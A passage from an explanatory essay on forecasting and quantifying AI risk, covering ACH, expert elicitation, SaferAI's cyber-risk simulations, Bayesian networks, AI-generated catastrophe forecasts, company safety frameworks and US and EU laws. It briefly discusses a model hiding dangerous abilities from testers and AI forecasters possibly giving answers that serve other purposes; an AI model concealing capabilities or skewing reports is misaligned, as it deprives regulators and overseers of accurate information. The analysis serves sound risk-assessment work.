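Both indicators are good choices, since people who expect slow progress would be surprised to see them soon, but they are hard to measure. METR's estimates of the time horizon become unreliable above 16 hours, and two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, so AI systems could pass the first mark before anyone can confirm it. For the second, Anthropic's 26% figure for August 2026 is the share of research and development that Claude "led". Forecasters should decide now whether that counts as "substantially automated", because agreeing will be much harder once the figure is 49%.

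Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track automation inside their own companies, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But developers have reasons to overstate or understate how much they have automated, including competition and the prospect of regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several imperfect signals, such as time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

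An indicator, even one that everyone can measure, helps test a hypothesis about AI only if the rival hypotheses predict different values for it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes forecasts of the money lost to cybercrime that the expert panel LEAP recently collected. These losses are easy to understand, but if analysts would expect them to rise 20% with or without better AI, a 20% rise wouldn't favor one hypothesis over another.

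### Experiments on analysts

Intelligence agencies have a formal version of this method, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seemed good enough. An analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks, row by row, whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst discards evidence that fits all of them and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which isn't always the one with the most evidence for it.

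ACH has done poorly in experiments. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had just learned ACH and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. Those using ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate.

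In an experiment that Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in 2019, 50 intelligence analysts did a similar task. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps, the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent. So ACH's failings may come partly from how people use it rather than from the idea behind it.

The table itself also loses information. In the spot check, a positive result is six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, but a clean result is only 2.25 times as likely if it is false as if it is true. Someone counting consistent and inconsistent marks could give the two results equal weight. The basic table has no place for the starting estimate of 20% either. Mandel and colleagues got much better results with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then combined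 the analysts' answers. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61%.

Training may help more than a table. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 people who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and war for a European government, more than half of all such analysts in the country. It also tested 118 master's students in risk-related subjects.

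Participants answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis. A score of 0 meant no confirmation bias, and 1 meant bias on every question. After about 40 minutes of training, they answered questions again. The training explained common biases and included an exercise, based on NASA's decision to launch the Challenger, in which people tend to look only at data that supports what they already think.

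The analysts showed less bias than the students, even on questions unrelated to national risk, which surprised the researchers. Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training, but neither group's bias came close to zero. The analysts' average stayed above 0.35 on every measure, before and after the training.

These results are encouraging for a forty-minute session, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also measured bias straight after the session and didn't check whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

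Both groups also thought they were less biased than the average person, and people's ratings of their own bias had no detectable relationship to how biased they were. A manager therefore can't identify the most biased analysts by asking them. A better approach is to have everyone write down in advance what would change their mind, and later compare this with what they did.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

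Suppose an analyst claims that a model is hiding its dangerous abilities so well that no test could reveal them. The analyst could then claim to be right about the danger if examiners find something, and about the hiding if they don't. The claim might be true, but a clean test result isn't evidence for or against it, because that result is equally likely whether the model is hiding dangerous abilities this well or has none.

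The analyst can often make a claim like this testable by looking for a different kind of evidence. One possibility is the early sign from the regulator's premortem, a gap between a model's results on dangerous tasks and on similar harmless ones. If examiners repeatedly found no gap, the claim would become less likely. An analyst who responds that the model must be faking its results on the harmless tasks too is no longer testing the claim.

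Leaving out a deadline has much the same effect. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that American cybersecurity policy has rested for thirty years on the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, with the worry of serious people taken as evidence that they are right. This criticism also applies to premortems. However convincing the two scenarios in the Belfer Center paper are, they add no evidence beyond what the authors had already collected.

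Lawson also relays a report by the news site Axios that AI companies expect a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. This forecast at least has a deadline, October 2027. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the companies are right about how dangerous the situation is, and thinks the chance of such an attack within the year is 60% if they are right and 5% if they aren't. If the year passes without an attack, the estimate that the companies are right should fall from 50% to about 30%. A missed deadline is evidence against the companies' view but doesn't refute it, and a second or third would matter more.

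Forecasters should also specify what would count as a hit. State of AI did this for its prediction that an AI-related attack would lead NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently. The UN Security Council had already debated AI in September 2025, but that debate was scheduled, so another like it wouldn't count.

### What the absence of evidence shows

Finding no evidence for a hypothesis counts against it if the evidence would probably have turned up were the hypothesis true. The clean spot check lowered the regulator's estimate from 20% to 10% because a check would find a missed capability 60% of the time if the hypothesis were true. If a check would have found one 10% of the time whether or not the hypothesis was true, a clean result would have left the estimate at 20%.

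The lack of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack so far is some evidence that such attacks are difficult or that few terrorists want to attempt them. It is weaker evidence about next year, because the obstacles may be disappearing. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by the analyst Holden Karnofsky that hardly anyone who wants to use a biological weapon knows how to make one, and that AI could supply the missing skills. If he is right, the long record without such attacks depended on a shortage of expertise that may not last.

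This argument could become another excuse for ignoring the evidence, so it needs its own test. Researchers could measure whether beginners with access to an AI system do better on safe laboratory tasks than beginners without it. The absence of attacks can't settle the question, but Karnofsky's explanation would become much less likely if several generations of models gave beginners no advantage.

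Under the annual-testing plan, the regulator may hear nothing for ten months after its examination. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous capability is in use. If it would have had a 90% chance of hearing about such a capability by now, silence lowers that estimate to about 2%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, silence lowers it to 18%. The regulator should therefore find out how likely it was to hear before it treats silence as reassuring. It could look back at several past changes to developers' models and count how many it learned about before the next examination.

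## Estimating how likely and how severe a failure would be

Testing rarely settles whether a feared failure will happen, so analysts also have to estimate its probability. They assign a probability to each step between the hazard and the harm, estimate how much damage would result, and work out how uncertain the overall estimate is.

### From a fault tree to a probability

In the regulator's fault tree, a dangerous model goes unnoticed if it crosses the capability threshold between examinations and the developer either misses this or keeps quiet. Suppose the regulator estimates:

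- a 50% chance that a model crosses the threshold
- a 20% chance that the developer's tests miss a crossing
- a 10% chance that the developer doesn't report a crossing it has noticed

In 100 such years, a model would cross the threshold in 50. The tests would miss it in 10 of those. The developer would notice in the other 40 and stay silent in 4. The regulator would therefore be unaware of a dangerous model in 14 years out of 100:

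*P* = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 14%

This is the chance that the regulator is unaware, at a point when nobody has been hurt yet. To estimate harm, the regulator would also need to know how likely someone is to use the model in an attack, how likely the attack is to work, and how much damage it would do if it worked.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Analysts can get some of the numbers in an AI risk model from records, but the records are incomplete because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Analysts fill the gaps through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts.

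Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe how SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, collected estimates from experts. For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts also wrote down their reasons, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and then individually gave a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and learn what the others think between rounds.

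Making these estimates is slow work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. It asked each of them for about 50 estimates on a single kind of attack, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability.

Experts also make mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they overlooked the figure they were given. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so some seem to have judged their own uncertainty much better than others.

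Asking what would happen if AI gained a particular ability can help analysts estimate risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. Nobody can check either rate directly, but anyone with the test can check whether AI has matched the virologists, which helps show which rate the experts would now apply.

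### Combining the steps by simulation

For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues estimate the average damage per year:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, then estimate how AI would change them. One of their nine models concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. The criminals steal a company's data, encrypt the originals and demand money. Two of the starting estimates, without AI, are:

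| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

The middle figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates. The researchers estimated 150 from the hours such a group could work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often the group would need a ransom to keep going. They also found a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 500 attempts per criminal per day, but that source had probably counted every phishing email or automated scan.

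Murray and colleagues put the chance of success at roughly 10%, so the most likely values give 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year. The two low values give about 8, and the two high values give 2,000. That range is too wide because, if the two quantities are independent, the chance that both are at or below their 5th percentile is 1 in 400.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* produces a more sensible range. A computer picks a random value for each quantity, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies them. It repeats this thousands of times to show how often the product falls in any given range. In SaferAI's version, all the values in one run come from the same expert. If that expert is pessimistic about several steps, the run combines those pessimistic estimates, so the final range reflects disagreement between experts.

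Simulation also corrects an error that comes from using only best guesses. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the limits were 75 and 500 and the most likely value were 200, the average would be 229. The average is higher than the best guess because the upper limit is further from 200 than the lower limit is. A model that multiplied several best guesses of this kind would underestimate the average damage.

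SaferAI also breaks the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The ransomware model includes 11 of these tactics, and the attack fails if any one of them fails. If all 11 were equally hard, each would need an 81% chance of success to give the attack a 10% chance overall. An AI system that raised each chance to 90% would roughly triple the overall chance, to 31%. Modest help at every step can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed, even if a test of any single skill shows only a small improvement.

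The evidence for individual steps is often thin. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, includes an estimate of how often ransomware attackers gain administrator privileges. The most likely value is 70%, with a range from 25% to 90%, accompanied by a note that the "source material is weak".

### What SaferAI's models found

SaferAI used two benchmarks to connect the models to AI capabilities. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Estimators had to say how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

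The models suggest that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine kinds of attack. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. An AI that solved every benchmark task would increase the damage considerably more. The reasons for the increases varied between models. In some, AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

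The AI of 2025 reduced the estimated damage in the models of espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This is probably partly an artefact of the estimation method. Human experts had estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models. For the others, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate it while playing five different cybersecurity experts. Claude argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But it also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the original estimates had a long tail of high values, and losing that tail lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to the attack.

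Murray and colleagues could compare Claude with the human experts on ransomware attacks against small companies. Claude's probabilities differed from the experts' by only 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these quantities, which widened the gap, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense if the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies language models as substitutes for expert panels, cites earlier work in which a model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

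Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't adapt, which could make the estimates too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which would make the total too low. When SaferAI ran the simulations, the best AI systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. AI has become much better at hacking since, so the estimates for a system that solves every task probably fit current systems better.

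Each simulation produces a dollar range for the *average* annual damage. The top of that range is a high estimate of the average, though readers can easily mistake it for the damage in the worst year in twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount, which Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows. Getting that probability would require experts to estimate rare, enormous losses separately, because people find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

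### When steps fail together

The regulator's 14% assumes that tests are equally likely to miss a crossing in every year. In practice, tests are more likely to be out of date when capabilities grow quickly, which is also when models are most likely to cross the threshold. Suppose half of years are fast and half are slow:

| | Fast year | Slow year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold | 80% | 20% | 50% |
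| The developer's tests would miss it | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| The regulator doesn't know about a crossing | 33% | 3% | 18% |

The averages for crossing and missing are unchanged, but the final answer rises from 14% to 18% because four out of five crossings now happen in fast years, when the tests perform worst.

Wording the question carefully can solve this problem. An expert who knows all these figures would give the tests a 20% chance of failing in a typical year. Asked how likely the tests are to miss a crossing *if there is one*, the same expert would say 29%, and the simple formula would then give 18%. SaferAI's experts likewise estimated each step of an attack on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded.

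*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed those problems. It says that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating all those relationships may add more uncertainty than it removes.

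A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. It lets analysts include only the relationships they think matter. Each box has a table of probabilities for every combination of values in the boxes that point to it. In the regulator's network, a box for the speed of progress would have arrows to "a model crosses the threshold" and "the tests would miss it".

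Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from evidence. If the regulator learns that a model has crossed the threshold, the chance that this is a fast year rises from 50% to 80%. As a result, the chance that the tests would miss a crossing rises from 20% to 29%.

Evidence about the tests themselves can matter even more. When a spot check found a capability that a developer's tests had missed, the chance that those tests would miss a crossing rose from 20% to 60%. Putting 60% into the original formula gives:

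*P* = 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 32%

One result has more than doubled the regulator's estimate. A regulator that updated its risk estimates only once a year could rely on the old figure for months.

### Choosing between the two proposals

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with one that uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. The group includes people behind both proposals, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

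Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) set out the second approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They found that developers' existing thresholds for dangerous capabilities are mostly vague or based only on what a model can do. Google, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" without saying how much uplift is sufficient. The AI company Magic was more specific. One of its criteria is met if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break into critical infrastructure.

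A network would instead estimate the probability that the overall risk has passed a level that requires action, such as pausing a release or ordering an audit. In the paper's case study on phishing, the factors include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them and how much of the work attackers can automate. The estimate also includes countermeasures, so a new defence can lower it even if AI keeps improving.

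Both groups represent their models as Bayesian networks. SaferAI starts with one kind of attack and follows it step by step to a financial loss, while Jackson and Raman's group starts with a decision and includes whatever affects it.

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, which makes it hard to show attackers and defenders responding to each other. These networks can also require many probabilities. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024.

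Jackson and colleagues expect analysts to need several models, because different decisions call for different ones. SaferAI's approach shows which step of an attack a safeguard would affect, so it seems better suited to choosing safeguards than to showing that a system is safe. Nine models can't cover every cyberattack, so the total damage they estimate is at best a lower limit. A regulator could use that total to argue that the risk is already too high, but a low total wouldn't show that the risk is acceptable.

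### Separating writers from underwriters

Neither approach can estimate the likelihood or severity of a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed stories about possible AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would then receive a summary. The teams would repeat the process to identify more possible catastrophes before any of them happen.

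The underwriters' estimates go into a formula that insurers call a *compound Poisson process*:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

*X*(*t*) is the total loss over *t* years, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Both the number and the losses are random. The average total loss is the expected number of catastrophes per year, times the number of years, times the average loss per catastrophe.

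Suppose catastrophes happen on average once every ten years and cost $10 billion each. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, but about 90% of years have no loss. An analyst who looked only at the last five years would have a 61% chance of finding no catastrophes and might conclude there was nothing to insure. *Dark Speculation* calls this habit of judging future risks only by past experience the Lucretius problem, and the stories are meant to counter it.

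The simple formula assumes that catastrophes occur at a constant rate, which is doubtful for a technology that improves every few months. *Dark Speculation* therefore also considers risks that emerge or change over time.

The mathematical analysis in *Dark Speculation* favours keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. There are also practical reasons to do so. Someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is a poor judge of how likely it is. Writers who also had to estimate the risk might leave out strange stories that they expected to rate near zero. Separate underwriters can reduce exaggerated fears and draw attention to neglected ones.

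But *Dark Speculation* also calls for stories that describe causes and possible responses in detail, and detail can mislead underwriters like anyone else. One solution would be to price a class of events instead of the exact story. An underwriter could read about a particular attack on a power grid, then estimate the chance of any AI-assisted grid attack that costs more than $10 billion.

The United States already does something similar for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks unlike any that have happened. The government describes each attack, including the place, time and weather, and insurers work out what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

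This shows that a government can get companies to estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. But the published example is limited to losses, which insurers can estimate fairly well because they know which buildings and workers they cover. Estimating the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is much harder, and the terrorism exercise provides little evidence that underwriters can do it.

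### Catastrophe forecasts from AI models

AI systems can now produce such probabilities automatically. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO reports the median forecast.

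The headline forecast is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered a similar question in May and June:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The AI models disagreed with each other too. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

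AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on capabilities. In September, the models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. Each model's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when conditioned on a score at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. That would raise a probability of 0.47% to roughly 0.7%.

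Some human estimates are far higher than either row of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the LEAP figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

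Much of the gap between the two expert surveys comes from how they define "catastrophic". In the survey of 272 experts, it meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while in LEAP it meant more than 800 million deaths. The $100 billion threshold isn't especially high, since cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year by some estimates.

Even so, the higher estimates are hard to accept together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one happening. The risks overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Experts may also give higher probabilities when they judge many dangers one at a time.

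*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports another figure. It isn't directly comparable with AIRO's forecasts either, because existential risk usually means extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future.

The case for taking AIRO seriously rests on AI models' record of forecasting other questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that an AI model had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. De Neufville (2026), who has worked with an AI forecasting company, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity means the difference was not statistically significant.

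A separate contest on Metaculus had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster in the summer 2026 contest, so the best people may keep a small advantage.

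This is impressive, but it provides little support for a forecast of 6% by 2050. Contests like these can score only questions that have already resolved. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on such questions had almost no relationship to their views on long-term risks, and the same may be true of AI models. Scoring rules also can't quickly distinguish between small probabilities. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2050, a forecast of 2% will have a Brier score of 0.0004 and a forecast of 6% a score of 0.0036, both close to the perfect score of 0.

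The models' forecasts may also not be independent of experts' published estimates, since the models have access to them. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues add that AI models would be estimating the risks of systems like themselves, and that more capable models might give answers that serve some other purpose. AIRO is probably most useful for spotting changes. If all four models' forecasts rose sharply in the same week, it would be worth checking which sources they had drawn on.

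### False precision and validation

Critics object that numbers like these look more exact than they are. A minister who reads "0.47%" may assume that somebody measured it. Adding inputs to a model can make this worse, because 50 weakly supported inputs look more scientific than five. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justified more complicated models.

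Modelers usually answer such an objection by checking the model against events. Insurers, for example, can compare a flood model with records of past floods. AI risk models are meant to help prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so waiting for enough catastrophes to test the models would defeat their purpose.

Analysts can still test parts of a risk model with an *uplift study*, which compares beginners with and without access to AI. If the risk model assumes that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing one step of an attack, such a study could show that the assumption is wrong. A result that matched the assumption would validate only that step, and studies can't include AI systems that don't exist yet.

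Supporters of numerical estimates also point out that people who avoid numbers still make the same judgements, but in words that are harder to challenge. Two officials can both call a failure "unlikely" when one means a 2% chance and the other means 30%. Murray and colleagues hope that publishing each estimate will let experts find where they disagree.

Numbers can also be useful for comparing options even when they are too uncertain to state the size of a risk. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. The regulator's three calculations show how this can happen. Suppose it can afford either to halve the chance that tests miss a crossing or to halve the chance that a developer hides one:

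| Calculation | No change | Half as many misses | Half as much hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Fast and slow years | 18% | 12% | 16% |
| After a positive spot check | 32% | 19% | 31% |

The regulator can't say whether its risk is 14% or 32%, but improving the tests is the better choice in all three cases. That would change if developers hid most of what they found, so the regulator should check how much it might be underestimating hiding before it spends the money.

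The objection is therefore right that the estimates are less precise than they look, but it doesn't justify giving up on numbers. It is stronger when a decision depends on an absolute figure, such as a rule that bans any system with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. If reasonable experts' estimates of that chance range from 0.3% to 6%, whether the system is banned depends mostly on whom the regulator asks. A regulator with such a rule should decide whose estimates to use and how to treat disagreement before a developer with a lot of money at stake is waiting for the answer.

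## How risk analyses enter decisions by governments and companies

A rule that bans any system above a certain level of risk needs an agreed estimate of that risk, which hardly anyone has. Leading AI companies mostly avoid this problem by basing their precautions on what a model can do, because they can test that. Lawmakers increasingly rely on these company policies, while other government planners prepare for several possible futures. In each case, someone has to understand the analysis and be willing to accept the drawbacks of acting on it.

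### From a feared failure to a capability threshold

In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will put particular safeguards in place or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the documents in which twelve companies published such commitments after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

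Meta's framework shows how a company can derive a threshold from a failure it fears. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as an automated break-in to a company network that follows the best security practices. It then describes how this might happen, with an AI system carrying out the whole attack, from entering the network to stealing the company's most valuable secrets, for much less than criminals charge for the service. Finally, Meta identifies the abilities a model would need, such as reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level, which testers can measure.

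A mistake in this reasoning would put the threshold in the wrong place. If a model can solve hacking challenges but fails in a real network, the threshold is too low, and the company pays for safeguards it doesn't need yet. If criminals could do serious damage with a less skilled model, the threshold is too high.

The threshold also has to allow for growth before the next test. Suppose analysts think that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours on hacking tasks, and that the horizon doubles every four months. A horizon just under 10 hours at one annual test could be close to 80 by the next. A company that tests once a year would therefore have to act at 10 hours, while one that tests every four months could wait until 40.

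OpenAI's framework had one of the few numerical thresholds. A model would cross it if AI let the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. This is clear enough to check, but the check takes months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

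A model's safeguards need a standard too. A company could promise, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them will succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set such a figure.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if, for every criterion, it copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

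| Part of risk management | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Risk modelling, one of the criteria for identifying risks, should connect a threshold to a feared failure. Meta scored highest on it with 41%. xAI came second with 31%, partly because it broke down the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. No company published a probability or a severity for its scenarios, so at best they had filled in the first of the three columns in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

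OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. The companies also had almost no process for finding new kinds of risk, and all of them scored 10% or less in that area.

These scores are low partly because the standard is strict, drawing on methods that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI,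 which had also helped the company G42 write its framework, which came third.

But the missing probabilities are still a problem, because a company can't show that a threshold keeps risk at an acceptable level if it hasn't estimated the risk or decided what level is acceptable.

### Promises to stop

Four companies shared the top score, 50%, for committing to halt development if their safeguards fall short, but each commitment was incomplete. OpenAI's didn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's was clearer about training than about release. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Meta's applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios Meta feared, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could do the same.

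Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another company had already released an equally dangerous one without safeguards. That can be true for one company, but if every company reasons this way, standards could fall across the industry without any of them breaking a promise.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that wrote a poor threshold years ago shouldn't have to keep it. But a promise to stop matters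 most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company will most want flexibility.

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods, and that experts don't agree on what they are.

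One reason to leave the term open is that, if the EU had written the methods of 2025 into the Code, companies might have kept using them after better ones appeared. For now, though, one company could submit a few written scenarios, another could submit a simulation built on expert estimates, and both could claim to have complied.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Like the EU's Code, it leaves the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as one. A company that promises to test its models every month can violate its framework much more easily than one that says it "may consider" testing them, so the law could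 give companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more.

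A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A yearly audit is a good way to check things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own procedures. It has the same weakness as the annual-testing plan when used to check what the models can do.

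Any law that relies on companies' own frameworks lets the companies decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Legislators may not know enough to decide this themselves, but they could at least require each company to publish the scenario behind each threshold and the probability it assigns to that scenario, so that outsiders can challenge both.

### Planning without an agreed forecast

Forecasters can't tell governments when a dangerous capability will arrive. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than plan around a single date. Officials can then separate actions worth taking in every scenario from those that make sense only if AI develops quickly. Under the annual-testing plan, hiring skilled examiners would be useful whether a dangerous capability arrived in 2027 or 2040. Strict emergency rules would be easier to justify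 if it arrived in 2027.

Different decisions also need different kinds of evidence:

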